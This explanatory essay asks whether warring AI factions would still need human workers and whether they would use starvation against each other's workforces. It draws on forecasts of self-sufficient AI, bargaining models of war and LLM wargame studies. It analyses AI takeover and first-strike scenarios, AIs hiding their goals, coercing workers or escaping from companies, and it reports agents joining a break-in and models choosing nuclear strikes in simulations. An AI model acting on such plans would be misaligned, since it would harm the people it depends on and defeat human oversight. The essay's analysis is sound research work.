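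Much of the hunger caused by the attacks will be in other countries. allAfrica's *As Wars Spread, the Global Food System Unravels* (2026) reports that grain shipments through the Bosporus were down 40 per cent on a year earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Making of a Global Hunger Crisis* describes strikes on ships in the Black Sea in October. Ukraine has sent wheat to Somalia, Sudan and Yemen since 2022 under a relief programme. Article 54 protects the civilian population of a country at war, so a family in Mogadishu that can't afford bread has no obvious claim under it.

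### Does the ban restrain anyone?

In 2018 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, which condemned starvation as a method of warfare and asked the secretary-general to warn the Council when a conflict threatened to cause famine, but set no penalties. By 2025 monitors had confirmed famine in both Sudan and Gaza, the first time this century that they had confirmed it in two places at once. The Council on Foreign Relations blames deadlock in the Security Council, where the permanent members hold vetoes and are often close allies of the countries using food as a weapon.

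The ban has at least changed what governments will admit. Few ministers would now speak of an enemy's hunger as openly as Churchill did in 1919. Gallant's announcement was an exception, and Israel's lawyers have not defended it as a lawful way to wage war. Most governments deny that they are starving anyone and dispute the figures. But denial is easy, and the need for it may only push governments towards restricting food through slow inspections and missing permits.

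Gaza is the best evidence that outside pressure can work. Aid rose when the United States and others demanded it, both in the period the ICC judges examined and after the famine of August 2025. The law may have strengthened those demands, though it's hard to separate its influence from that of photographs of starving children. Sudan's armies also had foreign backers, but nobody pressed them as hard.

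Restraint is also hard to see, since nobody counts the sieges that commanders decided against. It is easier to compare food crises where aid arrived in time with those where it didn't. Somalia's famine of 2010–12 killed nearly 260,000 people, about half of them children. The country came close to famine again in 2017 and 2022, but far fewer people died, partly because aid increased before famine took hold. Carl Skau, the acting head of the WFP, told the Security Council in August 2026 that the warnings about Sudan had been just as visible, and that governments had failed to act on them.

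## Would an AI faction depend on human workers?

Denying food to a population can weaken an enemy's war economy only if the enemy needs that population's work. Hunger among miners could have reduced Germany's shell production in the First World War because no machine dug coal by itself. Some people who write about the future of AI expect wars between AI factions, meaning AI systems that pursue their own goals against other AI systems, using whatever people and machines they control. Hunger could weaken such a faction only if it still needed human workers.

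No AI faction exists, so most of this section is about possible futures. There is good evidence that AI systems need human labour today, and reasonably good statistics on robots. How long AI will keep needing people is a matter of judgement. Only arguments and historical analogies support the idea that people would end up on both sides of a war between AIs.

### What people do for AI now

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which draw electricity from the ordinary grid. People run the grid's power plants and replace the parts that break. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the chips last about five to seven years. Replacements come through one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which each step relies on a few key companies scattered across the world. Much of the know-how exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

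Without human workers, an AI faction would probably lose electricity long before its chips wore out. If the chips' ages were evenly spread, a faction that couldn't replace them would lose about a sixth of its computing power each year.

People also build the data centres, and in 2026 there were not enough of them. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reported in June that a shortage of skilled labour could slow construction despite billions in funding. According to Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*, a staffing firm advised employers to recruit from telecoms and the electricity grid, which would draw workers from the grid that data centres depend on. In states where data centre construction is booming, pay for skilled tradespeople is growing faster than in homebuilding, according to Osmonbekov (2026),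 in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*. These shortages limit how fast AI can expand. A faction that stopped expanding could do without most of the builders, but it would still need the people who keep the power on.

Nobody has counted all the people AI depends on. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guessed that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain AI (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). That is about one per cent of humanity or less, but the number would be higher if it included the farmers who feed them.

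### Would killing everyone doom the AI too?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that if that happened, the AI would lose too, because the power grid would fail and nobody would make new chips.

An AI that expected to work out how to do all these jobs itself would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. People would probably notice the tests, because running a chip factory is much harder to hide than lying about its goals. The AI could try to persuade or enslave workers with the right skills, but it would need particular people in many countries, not just whoever was easiest to win over. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might go ahead anyway, though AI Impacts argues that an AI without long-term goals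 would also have less reason to seize power.

One reader fairly objected that the article never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. An AI could stockpile chips or run far fewer copies of itself. But it would still need electricity, and the article's argument seems right for an AI that attacked today.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems that share software and hardware can all fail at once, and people restore them. An AI copies itself more slowly if it spends resources on helping people, but if people restore the helpful AIs first, helping works like insurance. Helping stops being worthwhile if people can't tell which AIs helped them, or if AIs become good enough at repairing themselves.

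When AIs in the model can't repair themselves at all, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and they never drive human numbers to zero, though those numbers can still fall a long way. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but it's a useful warning that an AI's dependence on people may prevent extinction and still allow a great deal of harm.

Dependence also gives a faction a reason to keep its own workers alive, but not necessarily its rival's. (The chip supply chain is a possible exception, since both sides might rely on the same engineers.)

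### When could AI do without people?

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone to watch for. A population of AI systems, including the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support it, is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died.

The AIs would first have to keep the power on and replace whatever wore out. For a while, they could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by improving their own software. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres and power plants. Eventually they would need new materials, new science and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

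To survive without human workers, AI has to be doing their essential jobs already, or be able to take them over quickly. If people still ran all the power plants and an AI had no robots, it might not survive without them, even if it was clever enough to run a plant. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and is more likely than not within ten.

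Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages in the replacement of human workers by AI. Today, if people stopped working in any major sector, its output would fall to nothing, because even machines like combine harvesters need people to run them. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a sector going without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", people only slow the work down, and their labor is worth less than the food they eat. She expects AI research to go through these stages first, followed by chip and power production.

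On this scale, a faction that lost all its human workers to hunger would stop altogether if it had not yet reached adequacy, slow down if it had, and lose nothing if it had reached supremacy.

Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is much further off. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving. His median forecast is 50 years. His main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars work, but he expects the company to need years to expand. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with a human's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable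 ones.

### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects software is the bigger problem, in which case the robots already on sale would become useful as AI improves. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week for a new elbow motor isn't worth buying.

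Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire people for the rest. Those last few tasks are scattered around the world. If AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

Some of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AIs to do these jobs, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be very profitable. She also expects AIs to get much better at learning by trial and error.

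Her answer seems stronger. In Lee's scenario, the experts vanish before anyone has recorded what they know, while on her timeline companies have ten years to record it. But if a war began next year, companies would not have had time to do this, and the engineers would be very hard to replace.

Cotra and Lee came closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone. Cotra asked about a world in which AI supplies all the expertise, and unskilled people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people would accept it. He doubts that Cotra's figure of a thousand people would be enough, and suggested tens of millions, though he admitted he didn't know the number. Cotra also thinks AIs could take over the world while they still needed people for physical work.

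Both said what would change their minds. Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. She also wants someone to track over time how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easily they can be repaired. If specialised robots improved quickly while companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

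### Robots in 2026

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and projects more than 50,000 for the full year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter.

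Forecasters expect slower growth from here. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts about 510,000 shipments a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 79 per cent a year. JPMorgan expects American production of 300,000 to 400,000 in 2030 and 1.5 million in 2035, or growth of about a third a year between those years (Gunn 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). The table starts from 50,000 robots in 2026 and follows three paths, ignoring breakdowns.

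| Growth in humanoid shipments | Shipped in 2036 | Total shipped, 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 51 million | 102 million |
| 79% a year throughout | 17 million | 38 million |
| 79% a year to 2030, then a third a year | 3 million | 11 million |

Of the three growth paths, only yearly doubling for a decade would produce Lee's 100 million robots by the time Cotra expects self-sufficient AI. But Cotra speaks of needing millions, and all three paths reach that. She and Lee mainly disagree about how good the robots would have to be and how many jobs they would have to cover.

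The uses of today's humanoid robots support Lee. In Counterpoint's figures, entertainment, research and the collection of training data took more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots between them for all the world's factories and warehouses. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a rival firm that puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, so the two firms must classify the robots very differently. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid in California that autumn, but EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said how many it will make.

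Ordinary industrial robots matter far more than humanoids at present. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), a trade body, counts a record 5 million in the world's factories, or 152 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Even South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066 per 10,000, or about nine employees for each robot. The federation doesn't expect humanoids to become universal factory helpers in the near or medium term.

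That could change quickly once robots help build robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that makes its own parts, factories, power plants and chips and keeps doubling without human labour. Even in that scenario, people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so growth would start gradually.

### Would people be on both sides?

An AI faction can starve its rival's workers only if the rival has human workers. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people instead of trying to overthrow governments. One argument in online exchanges about his posts is that people would side with different AIs because they are already divided. An AI that escaped from an American company might ally with North Korea, for example, and its opponents would use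 AIs of their own. People could refuse to work for any AI only if they formed something like a worldwide cartel, which their existing conflicts make very unlikely. So a war would more probably be between AIs, with people on both sides, than between AI and humanity.

Critics reply that AIs that could jointly overpower humanity would have little reason to trade with people, since they could take everything and divide it among themselves. They point to the European powers, which fought each other constantly but still divided up much of the world and often excluded their native allies from the settlement. But the same history includes long periods when people fought for rival outsiders, so the two views differ less than they seem to. AI wars might also consist mostly of hacking and propaganda, with the loser giving up before anyone went hungry.

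There is some evidence that AIs can misbehave together. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But all of these agents were in one company's test, so it is weak evidence of how AIs belonging to hostile governments would behave. AIs seem more likely to be loyal to rival owners at first, because the companies and governments that own the data centres already compete. Those divisions are less certain once AIs no longer need owners.

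### When nobody needs the workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their security without a war between AIs or an AI that wanted to harm them. Firms and governments look after people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people need. AI-run firms could also outbid people for land and energy, making food unaffordable even in a rich economy. Workers would lose their entitlement to food, as Sen's labourer does when the price of rice doubles.

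Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil money and so depends less on its citizens. Such a government could feed everyone from the profits, but that would give it power over them, as the flour ration gave Saddam Hussein's government power over Iraqis.

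The comparison describes only a tendency, since Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. Voters would have time to secure a share of AI profits before their work lost its value, although Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The worst outcomes require AI to replace nearly all human labour, which Lee thinks is decades away.

Until then, at least one side in a war between AI factions would have a practical reason to keep its workers fed. People whose work no faction needed would depend on law or goodwill for their food. In occupied Kharkov in 1941, neither did much to help people who had no work with the Germans.

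## Could rival AI factions use starvation against each other's workers?

Rival AI factions could use hunger as a weapon only after they became able to fight each other and before they could do without people. Even then, the damage would probably be small, and a faction would have faster ways to hurt its rival. No such factions are known to exist today, so the arguments rest on incentives, history and a few experiments with language models.

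### How much output would a faction lose?

Denial works only if the rival's workers get less food, do less work because of it, and leave a gap that the rival can't fill. A simple formula puts these steps together:

loss of rival output = share of output needing human labour × share of that labour lost × share of the lost labour that the rival can't replace

Suppose that 60 per cent of a faction's output (its electricity, chips and machines) needs human labour, that hunger removes 30 per cent of that labour, and that the faction finds substitutes for half of what it lost. Output would fall by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. These values are invented, and nobody has real ones, but changing them one at a time gives some idea of what matters.

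| Invented case | Output needing people | Labour lost | Lost labour not replaced | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| No substitutes for missing workers | 60% | 30% | 100% | 18% |
| Rival feeds its key workers first | 60% | 5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Machines do most of the work | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |

Only severe hunger would remove 30 per cent of the labour. Even in Japan in the summer of 1945, hunger was only one of several reasons factories lost so many working hours. In this example, rationing protects the rival just as well as automation does, and Germany rationed food in the First World War without any new technology.

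The formula can understate the damage when a few people do jobs that everything else depends on. If a faction's machines stopped without their human operators, output would fall in proportion to the operators' labour. The loss would then be 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, even if people did only a tenth of the work. But a faction could easily feed such a small group.

It can also overstate the damage, because a faction can choose which output to lose. If the faction protected war production as well as German managers did under Allied bombing, a 9 per cent loss of total output would cut war production by about 4 per cent.

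Even that loss would take a long time to affect the fighting. A faction keeping its computing power steady would replace about a sixth of its chips each year. If hunger cut its chip supply by 9 per cent for a year, it would end with about 1.5 per cent less computing power. A faction expanding quickly would lose more.

### Why a faction might try it anyway

A faction would guard its data centres closely, but it couldn't guard every farm, ship and shop its workers depended on. Britain chose a distant blockade for a similar reason.

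An AI faction could also easily deny causing hunger, leaving its rival to blame the weather or high prices. But a faction that denies causing a famine can't offer to end it in return for concessions. Secret starvation could therefore work only by weakening the rival's workforce, which happens slowly.

Law might restrain AI factions less than it restrains governments. Article 54 binds the parties to an armed conflict, and the International Criminal Court can try only people. An AI system has signed no treaty and can't be imprisoned, but the people who worked with it could be, which might matter to a faction that needed their help. A faction that wanted human allies would also have some reason to care about its reputation, as governments do.

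### Why it would probably choose something else

The Allied navies could isolate Germany because it had a coastline and borders. The workers of two AI factions might live in the same countries and buy food in the same markets, so a shortage that one faction caused would raise prices for its own people too. Both factions might also rely on the same electricity grids and the same few chip companies.

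The rival would have time to retaliate, because starvation takes months to weaken a workforce and the rival would keep most of its strength in the meantime. If the attacking faction also depended on people, the rival could starve them in return, and the attacker could lose.

A faction could hire its rival's workers instead of starving them. In the formula, the rival loses as much when a worker changes sides as when one is too hungry to work, and the other faction gains the labour. Britain couldn't recruit miners from the Ruhr in 1916 because they lived in enemy territory, but AI factions could probably make job offers to each other's workers online.

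Targeting chips and electricity would work faster than targeting food. A data centre stops when it loses power, whereas hungry people keep working for weeks or months. Likewise, shortages of oil and raw materials did more than hunger to weaken blockaded Germany in 1918 and Japan in 1945.

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects a war between AIs to be faster still. The writer argues that a very capable AI would see any rival as a future threat and destroy it before it could react. The attacker would secretly locate the rival's computers and backups, then strike them all at once, perhaps within seconds. People would see only an advanced system that had failed for no clear reason. A. Nobody accepts that some AIs might want to cooperate, but thinks a single AI built to destroy the others would force all of them to strike first.

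If that is right, the war would end too quickly for hunger to affect it. But A. Nobody admits that the idea is speculative and lists several problems with it. A capable AI would keep backups and perhaps hidden copies, researchers might notice if one project after another collapsed, and some AIs might prefer to coexist.

Backups are a serious problem for this account. The attacker waits until it can reach every copy of its rival, but it may never be sure it has found them all. The claim that one aggressor forces everyone to strike first is also weak. A. Nobody's comparison to the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't support it, because no nuclear power has ever used them on another. A first strike that fails leaves the attacker with an enemy that knows what it did.

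If neither faction could destroy the other quickly, the war would last longer and supplies would matter more. Food could then become a target, though probably after power and chips.

### Would the factions make a deal instead?

Most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses political scientists' bargaining model of war to apply this idea to a conflict between AIs and people. Much of his argument also applies to two AI factions.

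In the model, two sides compete for resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything that the war hasn't destroyed. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gave each of them more than 0.4. If one side has only a 30 per cent chance, it expects 0.24 and its rival expects 0.56. In both cases the expected payoffs from fighting add up to 0.8, which leaves the 0.2 that war would have destroyed to be shared in a deal.

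The threat of starvation makes war more damaging, so it ought to make a deal more attractive. But a faction that values people only for their labour will count a famine only as lost output. In the example above, the loss was 9 per cent when most work needed people and 1.5 per cent when little did. As people became less useful, their deaths would give such factions less reason to avoid war.

Goldstein describes three ways bargaining can fail. One is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each side in the example believed it had a 70 per cent chance, each would expect 0.56 from fighting, and no deal can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely with AI, because test scores don't translate into odds of winning a war and there are no past wars to learn from. He also expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently. That problem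 might be smaller between two AIs, particularly if they had learned from similar data.

Deals can also fail because power is shifting. A side that expects to grow much stronger can't convincingly promise to keep to today's terms, so its rival may prefer to attack now. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. AI systems could improve suddenly, and a faction might also be close to becoming self-sufficient. Its rival would know that hunger would soon stop working as a threat, and might use it while it still could.

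The third failure is that the two sides may not find limits that both will respect. Goldstein draws here on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that limits in war hold when they are obvious and apply to both sides. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein illustrates the problem with these payoffs, in which the first number in each cell goes to faction A and the second to faction B:

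| | B fights a total war | B fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **A fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both factions do best if both hold back, but a faction that holds back alone gets nothing. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A expects a payoff of 0.4q from holding back and fighting a limited war, and 0.1 + 0.2q from fighting a total one. Holding back is therefore better for A only if q is above one half.

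Goldstein worries that people would have nothing to offer in return for AIs sparing human civilians, because there may be no AI civilians. Two factions that both relied on people would not have that problem. Each could threaten the other's workers, so both would gain from a rule against starving them. Once one faction no longer needed its workers, it would have little to fear from retaliation in kind, so the rule would become fragile and the other faction's workers would be in the most danger.

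Goldstein suggests that trade would give both sides more to lose from war. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib developed this idea in their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which proposes letting AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts. Both sides would benefit from repeating small exchanges, and the chance of future ones would give them a reason not to attack. This seems a sensible way to make war less likely, but trade did not stop Germany from fighting many of its best customers in the First World War.

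When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, readers raised two other objections. One reader doubted that there would be a single AI side and a single human side. Goldstein answered that one AI, or several acting together, would only need to become strong enough to compete with states. Rival factions fit the reader's picture better than Goldstein's, but the model works for them too. Another reader thought that a dangerous AI might be more like an asteroid than a rival, with nobody to negotiate with. The model would then be useless, but most of the reasons for starving a rival's workers would no longer apply either, since they depend on planning and threats.

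### Hunger that nobody intends

People could also go hungry without any faction trying to starve them, and this seems more likely than a deliberate famine. Warring factions would compete with farms and food companies for electricity, land and transport. If the factions outbid them, food would become expensive, and people whose wages hadn't risen could no longer afford enough of it.

In the First World War, Germany lost more food to its own mobilisation than to the Allied blockade. The German government wanted its people to eat, but it gave shells priority, and people went hungry as a result.

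An AI faction that still needed workers would have a reason to correct this sort of mistake, at least for its own people. It would have much less reason to notice hunger among people who worked for nobody, or in countries outside the war. The war in Ukraine has likewise threatened food supplies as far away as Somalia.

Damage to shared systems could cause starvation too. Two factions attacking each other's computers might disrupt a power grid that millions of other people use. Automated systems can also react to each other faster than people can intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. The market recovered quickly, but food production could take longer because farmers who miss a planting season have to wait for the next one.

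An agreement not to starve each other's workers would do little to prevent hunger that is a by-product of disrupting shared systems. Article 54 might not help either, since it concerns starvation as a method of warfare. Protecting people would take rules about the systems themselves, such as an agreement to leave power grids and ports alone.

### People already use AI to attack infrastructure

Today's attackers are people using AI tools. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) The targets included several critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI hasn't identified the attackers, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks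 targeting U.S. government* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Some of this year's attacks came close to the systems people need to live. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August American agencies described an "active threat" to equipment used in energy, water and agriculture. Around the same time, hackers interfered with water systems in several American towns. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) also cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days.

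The harm was limited. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. The British shutdown did not affect the wider power supply. Experts told Sabin that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers get into such systems, but had reduced the time and expertise they needed. One expert had only medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks, which supports the point about deniability.

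These attacks make it more plausible that a future faction, or a government using AI, could damage services that civilians depend on and leave investigators unsure who was responsible. None of the attacks is evidence of an AI with its own goals.

### What language models do in wargames

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air war in which language models controlled imaginary countries. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 were each used in 30 simulations, with one model playing all six countries. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes.

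| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian site | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Civilian sites included hospitals and refugee camps. Dual-use sites, which serve both civilians and the military, were ports, power facilities, railway stations, bridges and telecoms hubs. Drinkall used three past attacks to assign each type of target an expected number of civilian deaths. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the war to 27.7 in the last five.

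Together, the countries could take up to 252 actions in each simulation, and five of the 30 options were strikes on civilian sites. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 such strikes, so all three models mostly avoided them. They were much more likely to hit dual-use sites. Those strikes are more relevant to hunger because food travels through ports and railways. But Drinkall's list had no farms, food stores or waterworks, so the models could not attack the food supply directly. Drinkall also notes that half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression.

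*Survival Games* (2025) deals more directly with hunger. Language models play two humans and a robot who start with equal amounts of food and can't get more. They can give food to each other or take it from each other, and a character who goes without for too long dies. The simulation is a useful test of whether models will share, but none of the characters has a workforce to feed or a war to win.

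Using hunger to coerce an enemy works only if the enemy gives in, and a study of simulated nuclear crises suggests that some models rarely would. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from minor to complete surrender, but never chose any. When one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other became less aggressive only a quarter of the time.

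The setting probably explains part of this, since the models were playing leaders of nuclear superpowers in games with a winner, and several scenarios punished backing down. Deadlines also seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Still, if AI leaders resembled these models, starving their workers would lead to a counter-attack more often than a surrender, and sanctions didn't make Saddam Hussein surrender either.

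*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied when models hold back from attacking. Four models played 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing in every round, and any attack ended the game. In the basic game, two players didn't know how many rounds there would be, and 65 per cent of games ended in war, almost always in the first round. War broke out in 81.3 per cent of games with three players, and in every game when two players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. When players could send each other public messages, 42.5 per cent of games ended in war, although nothing forced the players to keep their promises.

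The game's rules made peace difficult. Attacking a player who did nothing brought the best result, whereas in Goldstein's example both sides do best by holding back. An attack also ended the game, so nobody could retaliate later. Starving a workforce is slow, and the victim could respond long before its defeat, so factions would have more reason for restraint than Chupilkin's players did. The benefit of communication might carry over to real factions, especially if they could check each other's promises.

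These results depend on how researchers set up the games, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made different decisions after researchers reworded a crisis or ran it again. Some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt told them to reason in Japanese instead of English.
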